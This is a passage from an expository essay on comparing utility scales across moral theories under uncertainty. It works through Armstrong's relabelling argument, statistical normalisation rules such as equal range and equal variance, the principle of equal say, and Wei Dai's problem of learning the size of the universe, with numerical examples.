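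The relabelling sends a to d, because u(a) and v(d) are both 3.5. It also sends d to e and e to a, and it swaps b and c. Applying it twice takes a to e, whereas a mirror image applied twice would return every option to its starting place, so the symmetric argument does not apply here.

Armstrong next treats uncertainty about values as uncertainty about which label each option carries. We can picture the options as levers that each deliver one of five prizes, A to E. A single utility function w values the prizes at 3.5, 3, 2, 0.5 and −1. If u is correct, each lever delivers the prize with its own letter. If v is correct, lever a delivers E, lever b delivers C, and so on down the table. We know what each prize is worth but not which lever delivers it, so this is an ordinary problem of risk.

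With a credence of 0.6 in u, lever b offers a 60% chance of a prize worth 3 and a 40% chance of a prize worth 2. Its expected value is 2.6, the highest in the table. Lever d is best when the credence in u is below 0.25, c from 0.25 to 0.5, b from 0.5 to about 0.86, and a above that. Lever e is never best, because b, c and d are all better on both theories.

The two lists don't have to match from the start. Suppose someone had written v in other units, as 20, 80, 100, 110 and 50. In ascending order, the gaps between these values are 30, 30, 20 and 10, and the gaps for u are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Each gap in v is 20 times the corresponding gap in u, so the lists match once we divide v by 20 and subtract 2. The exchange rate for these units is therefore 1/20. Armstrong's example also looked irregular until he rescaled it.

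Armstrong's post contains a notational slip. He writes i for the map that gives each option its own letter, and i∘ρ (apply ρ, then i) for the second map. Under his definition of ρ, the second map should be i∘ρ⁻¹, where ρ⁻¹ undoes ρ. His formula would give lever a the prize D, worth 0.5, although v(a) is −1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in u who followed it literally would choose e. The slip makes no difference for mirror images, where ρ and ρ⁻¹ are the same, and Armstrong correctly states the conclusion as maximising p·u + (1 − p)·v.

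### The pairing of options and labels

Owen Cotton-Barratt objected in a comment that Armstrong seemed to be getting "something for nothing" by turning an unfamiliar kind of uncertainty into a familiar one. He suspected a hidden assumption in the step that pairs each option with its own letter. He guessed that a different pairing would usually have led to a different recommendation. Armstrong replied that every pairing leads to the same recommendation, and that he had left this out of the post to save space.

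The proof is short. Let j be any one-to-one pairing of options with labels, and let j⁻¹ take each label back to its option. To make the labels represent u under this pairing, we have to give each label the value that u gives its option:

w = u∘j⁻¹

If u is correct, option s carries the label j(s), and its value is

w(j(s)) = u(j⁻¹(j(s))) = u(s)

If v is correct, option s carries the label j(ρ⁻¹(s)), and its value is

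w(j(ρ⁻¹(s))) = u(ρ⁻¹(s)) = v(s)

The pairing j has disappeared from both lines, so the expected value of s is p·u(s) + (1 − p)·v(s) whichever pairing we chose.

Cotton-Barratt suggested starting from i∘ρ. Lever a then delivers prize D if u is correct, so D must be worth 3.5. By the same method, C is worth 3, B is worth 2, E is worth 0.5 and A is worth −1. These are v's numbers. If v is correct, each lever delivers the prize with its own letter. So his alternative amounts to using the plain labels for v instead of u, and the expected values in the table stay the same. They would change only if we altered the pairing but kept the prizes' old values, and then the levers would no longer represent either theory.

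The result also holds when two options tie. Several relabellings may then turn one list into the other, but they differ only in how they relabel options of equal value, so each yields v.

### Equal shape and equal stakes

Cotton-Barratt was right to suspect an assumption, but it is in the scale of w rather than in the pairing. Suppose every prize is worth k times as much if v is correct. The labels still cancel, and the expected value of an option is p·u(s) + (1 − p)·k·v(s). This works for every k, so the proof can't establish that k is 1. In Armstrong's argument k is 1 because he gives w the same scale under both maps. Each label is then worth the same whichever theory is correct, as dollars were on one reading of Keiko's bets, and theories with the same shape have the same stakes.

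The best option depends on the assumed exchange rate, k. With a credence of 0.6 in u, the best option is a if k is below 0.25, b if k is between 0.25 and 1.5, c if k is between 1.5 and 4.5, and d if k is above 4.5.

A simpler attempt to turn uncertain values into uncertain outcomes meets the same difficulty. Chris Leong (2019), in *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, suggested that if we discovered apples were twice as valuable, we could pretend we had received twice as many apples. Scott Garrabrant replied that we can treat uncertainty about values like other uncertainty, but only after choosing a scale. The result can depend on whether we hold the value of apples or of oranges constant, as it did with humans and chickens. Armstrong agreed with Garrabrant and added that his own search for a general theory had produced no "nice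 answer".

Armstrong's argument covers only theories with the same shape, but a person can have good reasons to think that even two such theories have different stakes. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Abel is unsure whether only pleasure has value, only artistic and scientific accomplishment has value, or both do. He is certain how the two goods would compare if both had value.

| Option | Only pleasure | Only accomplishment | Both |
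|---|---|---|---|
| Lots of pleasure | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Lots of accomplishment | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Some of each | 50 | 100 | 150 |

If we halve the numbers in the accomplishment column, it becomes a mirror image of the pleasure column. The relabelling argument therefore sets the exchange rate at 0.5. At that rate, if Abel gave equal credence to the two single-good theories and none to the third, all three options would have an expected value of 50. But Abel thinks that each good is worth as much alone as alongside the other, so his rate is 1. At that rate, the expected values are 100 for lots of accomplishment, 75 for the mixed option and 50 for lots of pleasure. To follow the relabelling argument, Abel would have to ignore what he believes about the two goods.

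In a companion example, Beth is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable if both had value. She could reasonably think the two single-good theories are incomparable too. The relabelling argument would still give her a precise exchange rate, because it uses only the numbers within each column.

The simplest relabelling leaves every label where it is. It applies whenever two theories differ only in scale, like the two forms of utilitarianism that Sophie considered after she stopped favouring her friends and family. Both maps are then the same, so Sophie has nothing left to be uncertain about. MacAskill and colleagues call one theory an *amplified* version of another if it has the same structure but every difference in value is larger. They point out that the theories can explain their rankings differently even when the rankings match. On Sophie's kinship view, killing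 a stranger is wrong both because it reduces welfare and because it violates a special relationship. On the other view, only the loss of welfare counts, so it is natural to think the killing is less wrong.

They also describe Ursula, who used to think that wrongful acts were ten times as bad as wrongful omissions and now thinks they are equally bad. If she now thinks omissions are worse than she used to, she might be horrified by the deaths she has failed to prevent. If she now thinks acts are less bad, she might blame killers less. She ranks her options the same way in both cases, and the relabelling argument would treat the two views as one.

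Suppose someone's values all fade together, to a half, then a hundredth, then a millionth of their original strength. The theory keeps its original shape at every stage, so the relabelling argument restores it to full strength. At zero, every option is equally good and the theory has no influence. MacAskill and colleagues raise the problem of this sudden drop with the story of Meursault, who gradually stops believing in the value of art, then of other people, and finally of his own happiness. He would naturally say that he sees less and less at stake, but a method that uses only a theory's structure doesn't allow for that.

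Economists make a similar assumption about people. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, study a rule that scores each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, then adds up the scores. Suppose u and v belong to two people rather than two theories. On u, b is as good as an 8/9 chance of the best option and a 1/9 chance of the worst, while c is as good as a 6/9 chance of the best and a 3/9 chance of the worst. The first person therefore prefers b to c by 2/9, and the second prefers c to b by the same amount. Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent when two people's preferences conflict with equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Society must therefore be indifferent between b and c, which agrees with Armstrong's conclusion that they tie at equal credence.

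Karni and Weymark acknowledge that they treat people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not." They call this a normative assumption and quote the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought it rested on ethics rather than science. We may have good ethical reasons to count people equally without knowing how much each one feels, but it is harder to see why we should treat theories equally.

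How much this matters depends on what the exchange rate is for. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* lists three possible purposes of a common scale. The scale might describe how much is really at stake on each theory, limit the influence of high-stakes theories even where the true comparison is known, or give us something workable to use where no true comparison exists. Armstrong's story about levers and prizes fits only the descriptive purpose, since ordinary risk involves prizes whose values we already know. Someone with either of the other purposes could still set k at 1 to give the theories equal influence, but would have to defend equal influence directly.

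### Adding, dropping and splitting options

Even someone who accepts equal stakes can use the argument only when the lists match. Dropping option e, which nobody should choose, leaves the values 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 on u and −1, 2, 3 and 3.5 on v. No change of scale makes these lists match, so there is no relabelling. Adding an option that is worse than all the others on both theories can have the same effect, for example if it is worth −1.5 on u and −3 on v.

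The missing relabelling can affect the choice. For the original five options, every rule that sets a theory's scale from its own list of values, including rules that equalise ranges or variances, gives a rate of 1. Armstrong takes this agreement as suggestive evidence for such rules, though not as proof that they are correct in general. Without e, equalising ranges sets k at 2/3, and with a credence of 0.45 in u, the best option changes from c to b. Some dependence on which options are included may be unavoidable. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, start from the view that comparisons based on preferences alone must take account of options beyond the two being compared.

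Describing the options in more detail can also remove the relabelling. If we count pulling lever b with the left hand and pulling it with the right hand as separate options, the value 3 appears twice on u but only once on v. We can repair this with a measure, which gives each option a weight. The two ways of pulling the lever share b's original weight, and a relabelling has to match weights as well as values. The exchange rate then depends on the measure as well as the two lists of numbers.

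The argument applies too easily when there are very few options. If two theories disagree about which of two options is better, we can always rescale them into mirror images. The argument then implies that we should follow whichever theory we believe more, however much seems to be at stake on the other. In Raphael's case, the speciesist theory favours treating Martha by 1 and the other theory favours treating Baldwin by 3. If the argument is right, these differences are equal, and Raphael should treat Martha whenever his credence in speciesism is above one half. The same conclusion follows from My Favourite Theory, so Gustafsson's objection to that rule applies here too.

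Relabelling works better when applied to whole plans. Before Raphael reads the argument that will raise one of his credences to 0.6, he can choose among four plans for deciding between the safe option and the risky one.

| Plan | Speciesist theory | Non-speciesist theory | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe option | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Take the risk only if the speciesist theory gains | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
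| Take the risk only if the other theory gains | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Always take the risk | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Swapping the two middle plans turns each theory's column into the other's. The symmetric argument therefore gives an exchange rate of 1 for the numbers as they stand, and Raphael should always take the safe option. If he waits until he has read the argument and compares only the two options in front of him, he will take the risk. Armstrong's labels apply to strategies rather than single acts, so his version gives the better advice. But it requires Raphael to list every situation he might face before he can find his exchange rate.

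### Values without limits

On an infinite list, a relabelling may exist and still fail to fix the scale. Suppose there is an option for every real number s, and u(s) = s. The relabelling that sends s to 2s is one-to-one and covers the whole line, since every number is twice some other number. It also turns u into 2u:

u(2s) = 2s = 2u(s)

So u and 2u have the same list of values. In the lever example, the two theories might be on the same scale and differ only in which prize each lever delivers, or one might have twice the stakes of the other. We can't tell which from the list of values.

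This matters when theories conflict. Suppose v(s) = −s, so the theories rank the options in opposite orders. The relabelling that sends s to −s matches u with v, so k is 1. The relabelling that sends s to −s/2 also works, but it matches u with 2v, so k is 2. Now suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in u and 0.4 in v, and must choose between s = 0 and s = 1. If k is 1, the expected value of s = 1 is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she should choose it. If k is 2, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so she should choose s = 0. By varying the relabelling, we could justify any positive value of k.

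A relabelling can't turn u into 2u on a finite list of options unless every option has the same value. It moves values between options but leaves the highest and lowest values unchanged, whereas doubling u doubles the gap between them. A limit at only one end doesn't rule out such a relabelling, because doubling also works when the values are all the numbers from zero upwards. Total utilitarianism has no limit at either end, since we can always imagine adding more happy lives or more miserable ones.

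If s took only whole-number values, doubling would miss the odd numbers, and the step from one value to the next would fix the scale. The exchange rate would then depend on assuming that the smallest possible difference matters equally on both theories. If we instead added a measure, doubling would usually no longer count as a relabelling, because it moves options to places with different weights, but the scale would then come from the measure.

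Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, show that two people could discuss their preferences until they agreed completely and still not settle the scale. Suppose Ines gains 10 on her own scale from one outcome and Karl gains 4 on his from another. If Ines doubles Karl's numbers and Karl halves hers, Ines compares 10 with 8 and Karl compares 5 with 4, so both conclude that Ines gains more. If Ines instead triples Karl's numbers and Karl divides hers by three, they compare 10 with 12 and about 3.3 with 4, so both conclude that Karl gains more.

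Ines and Karl would also agree about totals. Ines adds her utility to twice Karl's, while Karl adds half of Ines's utility to his own, and these sums always rank joint outcomes in the same order. Narens and Luce prove that if utilities can take any real value and people add them up like this, every positive rescaling allows the same perfect agreement. They quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who thought that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another and nobody could discover it, as long as the difference was the same for every feeling.

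If Ines and Karl both assumed that their utilities ran from 0 to 1, there would be only one way to convert between their scales. But they would also be assuming that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is the same size for each of them, which is Armstrong's assumption again.

### Relabellings that ignore structure

Alex Mennen raised a different objection in response to Armstrong's wider work on combining utility functions. Real strategies and outcomes have a lot of internal structure, which an arbitrary relabelling may not preserve. For example, if a person will learn before she acts whether some event has happened, her strategy has one part for each possibility. A theory that follows expected utility evaluates the strategy by adding up the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities.

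Suppose she can choose between two actions if it rains and three if it is dry. The table shows how much each action adds to the value of her plan, after weighting by the chance of rain.

| Theory | Rain, action 1 | Rain, action 2 | Dry, action 1 | Dry, action 2 | Dry, action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

She has six plans, and on each theory their values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A relabelling therefore exists and, by Armstrong's argument, k is 1. But the relabelling doesn't preserve the structure of the plans. The plans worth 0 and 1 on the first theory differ only in what she does in the rain, while those worth 0 and 1 on the second differ only in what she does when it is dry. If we compared the theories separately for each kind of weather, equal ranges would give a rate of 1/3 for rain and 2 for dry weather.

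On Mennen's view, the equal lists in this example don't show a true symmetry between the theories. A person could still choose a rate of 1, but the matching lists are weak evidence that the stakes are equal, because they match only because the sums happen to be equal. Raphael's relabelling is better supported because it exchanges the theories together with the evidence that would favour each, so every part of a plan has a natural counterpart.

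Outcomes also have structure. *Intertheoretic utility comparison: outcomes, strategies and utilities* defines utility over histories that include a person's actions as well as her observations. News that she has succeeded at a task may mean different things depending on what she has just done. A relabelling could match one such history with an unrelated one just because the two have the same value. Mennen also pointed out that some outcomes are much easier to achieve than others. If impossible outcomes count, someone could change a theory's influence by adding fantastic outcomes that the theory ranks as extremely good or bad and its rival ranks as close to neutral. He acknowledged the natural reply that a way of combining theories should not depend on which outcomes later turn out to be achievable, and he left the question open.

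Mennen accepted some appeals to symmetry. People's preferences often have a similar structure, with each person caring most about what happens to themselves. If we swap what happens to Nora with what happens to Omar, her preferences may look much like his. Mennen thought such approximate symmetries help us judge whether an outcome matters more to one person than to another. This relabelling has more support than one based on matching numbers alone, because it pairs Nora's headache with Omar's, and we have some idea of how bad a headache is.

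## Matching whole distributions of value

Few pairs of theories are relabellings of each other, but we can still compare their lists of values in a looser way. We choose a figure for how spread out a list is, such as the gap between its best and worst values, and assume that the spread is equally large on both theories. If s(u) is the spread of the utility function u, the exchange rate is

k = s(u₁) / s(u₂)

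The figure has to double when every value doubles and stay the same when we add a constant to every value. Otherwise, k would depend on the numbers someone happened to use when writing a theory down. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this approach *statistical normalisation*. They discuss six versions:

- *Range*: the best value minus the worst. Economists call this the zero-one rule, and Lockhart proposed it for moral theories as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories.
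- *Mean to maximum*: the best value minus the average.
- *Mean to minimum*: the average minus the worst value. Amartya Sen mentioned a scale on which the worst option scores 0 and all the scores add up to 1. If both theories rank the same number of options, his scale has the same effect as this rule.
- *Standard deviation*: the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.
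- *Mean absolute difference*: the average gap between two options picked at random.
- *Mean absolute deviation*: the average distance from the median, or middle value.

A relabelling doesn't change which values appear in a list or how often, so all six rules give a rate of 1, as Armstrong does, when one theory is a relabelling of the other.

They give different results when the lists have different shapes. Suppose there are ten options. A two-level theory gives five of them a value of 1 and the other five a value of 0. An outlier theory gives one option a value of 1, one a value of 0, and the other eight a value of 0.5. A person must choose between option X, worth 1 on the two-level theory and 0.5 on the outlier theory, and option Y, worth 0 on the two-level theory and 1 on the outlier theory. The last column shows how confident she must be in the two-level theory before X is the better choice.

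| Rule | Spread, two-level theory | Spread, outlier theory | k | Credence needed to choose X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Mean to maximum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Mean to minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.224 | 2.24 | 0.53 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.18 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.71 |

At equal credence, the first three rules favour X and the others favour Y.

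The two rules that use the mean and one extreme give the same result as the range here only because both means are halfway between the extremes. Suppose one theory gives nine options a value of 1 and one a value of 0, while another gives nine options a value of 0 and one a value of 1. The gap from mean to maximum is 0.1 on the first theory and 0.9 on the second, so k is 1/9. Using the gap from mean to minimum, k is 9. The other four rules set k at 1, because swapping the 0s and 1s in one theory's list produces the other's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both rules that use only one extreme because they see no case for treating rare good options differently from rare bad ones.

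### Equal say

Lockhart defended equal ranges as a principle of fair competition among theories. He compared it to an election, where every vote counts equally even if some voters care more than others. Sen and Sepielli both objected that other rules look just as fair. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord choose between the rules by appealing to a *principle of equal say*, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions.

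They argue that equal ranges fail this test. In their example, another Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad things can be, from ten billion happy lives at the top to ten billion lives of agony at the bottom. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying.

Absolutism puts almost every option into one of two categories, so a lie moves an option from the top of its range to the bottom. If the theories are given equal ranges, one lie is at least as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Even if we count that as the loss of only ten billion lives, Sophie would have to save about 100 million people to justify the lie. At a credence in absolutism of 0.000001%, she would still have to save 100 people, so she shouldn't lie to save her family.

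Matching standard deviations gives absolutism less influence, but whether the reduction is large enough depends on the other values in the two lists. If half of all options violate the absolutist's rule, a lie lowers an option's value by two standard deviations. Sophie, who has 1% credence in absolutism, should then lie to save a family of four only if one standard deviation on the utilitarian theory is below about 198 lives. If only one option in a hundred violates the rule, a lie lowers an option's value by about ten standard deviations, and the limit falls to about 39 lives. The example is therefore a strong objection to equal ranges, but it supports matching standard deviations only under some assumptions about the options.

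### Distance from indifference

A theory that values every option equally never affects a decision. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggest measuring a theory's influence by how far its values are from indifference. They treat a theory's values for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The indifferent theories form the line on which all the coordinates are equal.

One of their examples gives two options values of −4 and 1. The nearest point on the line gives both options the mean, −1.5, so the distance is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.54. The standard deviation is 2.5. For a theory with values of 3 and 4, the distance is about 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.5. In both cases the distance is √2 times the standard deviation. With n options, mean m and standard deviation σ, it is

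√[(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] = √n · σ

Equal distances therefore mean equal standard deviations. The paper's proof leaves out the factor √n, which is correct only if we define the variance as the sum of the squared differences rather than their average. The factor cancels when two theories rank the same list. It would matter if we averaged distances over choices of different sizes, because larger choices would then count for more.

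This argument relies on straight-line distance. If we instead add the absolute differences in each coordinate, the nearest indifferent theory assigns every option the median value, and the argument supports mean absolute deviation. In the ten-option example, the distances are 5 for the two-level theory and 1 for the outlier theory. If we count only the largest difference in any coordinate, the nearest indifferent theory assigns every option the value midway between the best and worst. Both distances are 0.5, and the argument supports equal ranges, the rule that failed in Sophie's case.

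These two distances are the ends of an infinite family. Straight-line distance is the only member that treats all directions alike. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that this doesn't make it obviously correct, and that the choice may be a matter of mathematical taste. Each direction is a pattern of value across options, and it isn't clear why a fair rule should treat every pattern alike.

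### The power to change a decision

Their other argument comes from voting theory, where a person's voting power is the chance that her vote decides the election if all the ways others might vote are equally likely. Similarly, for a theory T, we suppose we don't know how someone's credence is divided among theories, add a tiny credence ε in T, and ask how likely this is to change her choice.

Suppose T favours option A over option B. The extra credence reverses the person's ranking only if her other theories together favour B by less than

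[ε / (1 − ε)] · (T(A) − T(B))

This is a narrow band just on B's side of a tie. The chance of landing in it is roughly proportional to its width, and so to the difference between A and B on T. Averaged over all pairs of options, the theory's power to change a decision is proportional to its mean absolute difference. Giving every theory the same chance of changing a decision therefore supports matching theories by their mean absolute difference.

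But some decisions matter more than others. Under utilitarianism, deciding whether to prick someone with a pin matters far less than deciding whether a million people die. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore multiply the chance of changing a decision by how much better the new choice is on T. That gain is again the difference between A and B, so we average the squared differences. The average squared difference between two random options is twice the variance. In the ten-option example, it is 0.5 for the two-level theory, whose variance is 0.25, and 0.1 for the outlier theory, whose variance is 0.05.

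The proof needs several assumptions:

- Shuffling the names of the options leaves the probabilities unchanged.
- The person's overall values vary smoothly, with some chance of a near-tie.
- The probability that one option is available doesn't depend on which others are.
- The chance of changing a decision, relative to the added credence, has a finite average across choices.

The third assumption is doubtful because the options in a real choice are related. If Nora can lie to the gunman, she can almost certainly also tell him the truth. If most choices offered one option that breaks a rule and one that doesn't, an absolutist theory would disagree with its rivals far more often than it would if options were paired at random.

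The gain also needs a unit. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord measure it on the same normalised scale the person uses to choose, and show that only equalising the theories' variances gives every theory the same expected gain. This tests whether a scale is consistent with itself, so it can't show that equal numbers on the scale represent equal amounts of real value.

Several of the other rules have a simpler interpretation in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, which treats a theory's spread as the most that someone who accepts it would sacrifice elsewhere to change how a decision is made. The range is the most she would sacrifice to take the decision away from a nemesis who would choose the worst option. The distance from mean to maximum is the most she would sacrifice to replace a random choice with her own, and the distance from mean to minimum is the most she would sacrifice to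 replace the nemesis's choice with a random one. The mean absolute difference is the most she would sacrifice to move from the worse of two random outcomes to the better. Variance doesn't fit this interpretation because it depends on squared values. In the voting argument, the square arises because the same difference determines both the chance of changing a decision and the gain from doing so.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer variance because it is the only rule that both arguments support, and because they find the assumptions that lead to it the most natural. This is a reasonable case for choosing variance over the other five rules, but a weaker case for one particular exchange rate, because a theory's variance depends on which options we count and how much weight we give each one.

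### Splitting an option

Suppose there are two options, with values of 0 and 1. If we describe the second more finely, as three options with no important differences, the values become 0, 1, 1 and 1. The range is still 1, but the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.433.

A rival theory that values the original options at 1 and 0 now has the list 1, 0, 0, 0. Its standard deviation also falls to 0.433, so matching standard deviations still gives an exchange rate of 1. But the gap from mean to maximum is 0.25 on the first theory and 0.75 on the rival, so the rate from matching that gap drops from 1 to 1/3.

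With more than two values, splitting can also change the rate calculated from standard deviations. In an example that MacAskill and colleagues use, both theories start with a mean of 10 and a variance of 54.

| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

If we count two ways of doing D as separate options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and k falls from 1 to about 0.95. This changes the best choice for someone with a credence of 0.39 in the first theory. Before the split, her best option is D, with an expected value of 13.4 against 13.1 for A. After it, A is better, at 12.8 against 12.7 for D.

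Tarsney (2019) discusses the same difficulty for the Borda rule, a voting method that scores options by their rank. MacAskill's solution in both cases is to add a measure, as we did for the two ways of pulling a lever. If D has a weight of 1/4, its two versions share that weight, and the variances stay at 54. When the values 0 and 1 become 0, 1, 1 and 1, the weights become 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the standard deviation stays at 0.5.

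A measure also makes it possible to normalise some theories that have no best or worst option, such as total utilitarianism. Suppose the options have values of 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The range is infinite, but the mean and variance are both 2. This works only if the weights shrink fast enough relative to the values. If the values were 2, 4, 8 and so on, each option would add 1 to the mean, making it infinite.

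### How the weights set the exchange rate

A measure solves the problem of splitting, but it adds a commitment that can matter more than the choice of rule. In the ten-option example, each of the outlier theory's two extreme options had a weight of 0.1. We can lower these two weights while keeping half the total weight on each of the two-level theory's values.

| Weight of each extreme option | k, range | k, standard deviation | k, mean absolute difference | k, mean absolute deviation |
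|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.24 | 2.78 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.07 | 25.3 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 70.7 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Neither theory's values have changed, but the rarer a person thinks the extreme options are, the more influence the outlier theory has when one of them comes up. Someone who matches standard deviations could get any rate above 1 by choosing suitable weights. Matching ranges instead avoids this dependence, but it ignores how common each value is, which caused the problem in Sophie's case.

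The weights also depend on which options we include. *Narrow* rules normalise within each choice, using only the available options. *Broad* rules use one scale for every choice a person might face. In 2020, Ord and MacAskill preferred broad rules in a paper with Cotton-Barratt but tentatively preferred narrow ones in a book with Krister Bykvist.

The paper's main objection to narrow rules is that they force a decision to have equal stakes on every theory, when the stakes can be higher on one theory than on another. For example, whether to tell a small lie might matter a great deal on a Kantian theory and hardly at all on a utilitarian one. Narrow rules can also lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate choices.

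The book replies that its rule applies only to theories with no true exchange rate, so there are no real differences in stakes for it to get wrong. It also argues that narrow rules are easier to use. A person can compare the few options in front of her, but she has little idea where they would rank among all possible options. The paper accepts this disadvantage because it aims to define the right choice, not to offer a method for finding it.

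Narrow rules have a further problem in Raphael's case. With only two options, matching standard deviations is the same as matching ranges, so Raphael follows the theory he believes more, and Gustafsson's objection to My Favourite Theory applies again. Normalising over whole plans would avoid this objection, but Raphael's later choices would then depend partly on options he can no longer reach, which Gustafsson finds equally implausible.

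### Weights from prior credence

A broad rule would most naturally weight each option by the person's credence that she will face it or choose it. This credence changes as she learns and acts, so the exchange rate between her theories would change too. She might then choose an option knowing that she would regret it once she had chosen it.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore keep the scale constant by using her *fundamental prior*, the credences she starts from before any evidence, which never change. They don't say what this prior should be. On a subjective view of probability, it is just a fact about her psychology. Two people with the same evidence, options and credences in the same theories could then still have different exchange rates.

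Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a person ought to do now depends on the priors she once had. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that the measure has no independent justification and is there only to make the theory work. The complaint has some force, since the argument from equal say is about how much influence theories should have and gives no reason to think a person's priors divide that influence fairly.

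The measure also doesn't solve a problem closely related to splitting. Suppose the list 0, 1 becomes 0, 1, 1, 1 because two new options become available, each as good as the second on every theory. The person had some prior credence in each new option, so these options add weight, and under a narrow rule the standard deviations change. Gustafsson objects that adding duplicates shouldn't affect what the person ought to do. A broad rule avoids this because its scale doesn't depend on which options are available.

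### Learning the size of the universe

A discovery can change how much influence each theory has, even if the theories' weights stay fixed. Under total utilitarianism, more is at stake in a universe that can support more lives. Wei Dai saw that this is a problem for anyone who puts theories on a common scale before learning how large the universe is.

Suppose the range of values on the total view is 1 if the universe is small and 1,000 if it is large. On a rival view, which cares only about people alive today, the range is 1 in both cases. We equalise the expected ranges and then find out how large the universe is. The table shows the range on the total view relative to the rival's once we know.

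| Earlier probability of a large universe | If the universe is small | If the universe is large |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.5 | 500 |

If small and large universes seemed equally likely, discovering that the universe is small leaves the total view with almost no influence. If a large universe seemed very unlikely, discovering that it is large gives the total view nearly all the influence. The person's credences in the two theories are the same throughout.

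If she equalises the ranges again once she knows the size of the universe, she can do worse in expectation on both views than under a plan she could have made earlier. Suppose a small and a large universe are equally likely, value is proportional to resources, and equal influence means dividing her resources equally between the views in either case. Equalising then has an expected value of about 250 on the total view and 0.5 on the rival. If she instead gives everything to the rival in a small universe, and 60% to the total view and the rest to the rival in a large one, the expected values are 300 and 0.7.

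Dai described such a trade in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014). Tom is a total utilitarian, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They think it equally likely that the universe can support about 10¹²⁰ computations or an unimaginably larger number. Tom agrees to give Eve his entire $1 million if the smaller number is right, and Eve agrees to give Tom $100,000 if the larger one is. Eve's expected gain is $450,000. Tom accepts because, in his view, extra money would do so much more good in the larger universe.

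Dai then applied this to a parliament of theories like the one Tomasik recommends, an idea Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed. Its delegates would have made the same kind of deal when a universe with unlimited computation still seemed possible. Physicists' best guess now is that computation is finite, so delegates who care little about the distant future should control Dai's parliament today.

One reply to Dai was that no deal is necessary. A philanthropist who learns that the universe is larger should give more to long-term causes simply because they now do more good. But to decide how much more to give, she still needs a scale for comparing good done on one view with good done on the other. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai grants that a total utilitarian may not agree to act as if such a deal had taken place. Refusing is understandable, since nobody made the deal, but it gives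 up the advantage that the earlier plan had on both views.

As a result, Dai became more sceptical of the parliamentary model, but noted that the same reasoning also counts against other methods. Using a fundamental prior doesn't avoid the problem, because the scale stays fixed. A person whose prior gave large universes much weight should therefore largely ignore total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be small.

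### Whether theories deserve equal influence

An election gives voters equal influence because they are people with claims to fair treatment. We might limit the influence of a "utility monster", someone with enormously strong preferences, out of fairness to everyone else. Sepielli points out that theories have no claims to fair treatment.

MacAskill and colleagues accept this objection when equal say is meant as an account of how theories really compare. But they argue that if two theories have no true exchange rate, it makes no sense to say that more is at stake on one of them, so equal influence can't misrepresent the stakes. They also give a reason for equal say that doesn't depend on fairness to theories. They argue that a rule for moral uncertainty should be neutral about which theory is right and shouldn't generally recommend acts that are very bad on a theory the person is almost sure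 of.

This second reason supports limiting the influence of a theory in which someone has only a tiny credence, as in Sophie's case. It doesn't show that influence should be exactly proportional to credence, because many rules between equal variances and no normalisation would also protect a theory that someone is almost sure of. The argument from incomparability is more direct, but works only where no comparison is available. Someone like Clara, who has reason to think that pleasure matters equally on both her theories, would lose that information if she matched variances.

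MacAskill and colleagues therefore combine the methods. They first group the theories that can be compared with one another and calculate expected choiceworthiness within each group. They then match the variances of the groups, giving each group a weight equal to its total credence.

This can give a narrow majority within a group far too much influence. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.27 in a theory that favours option A over option B, and 0.25 in a comparable theory that favours B by the same amount. Her remaining credence of 0.48 is in a theory that also favours B but can't be compared with the other two. The two comparable theories form a group, which favours A very slightly. Matching variances makes this slight preference as large as the third theory's preference for B. The group also has more weight, 0.52 against 0.48, so A beats B overall, although the person is 73% confident that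 B is better. If she had treated all three theories as incomparable, B would have won easily.

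## Neutrality between outcomes and irrelevant alternatives

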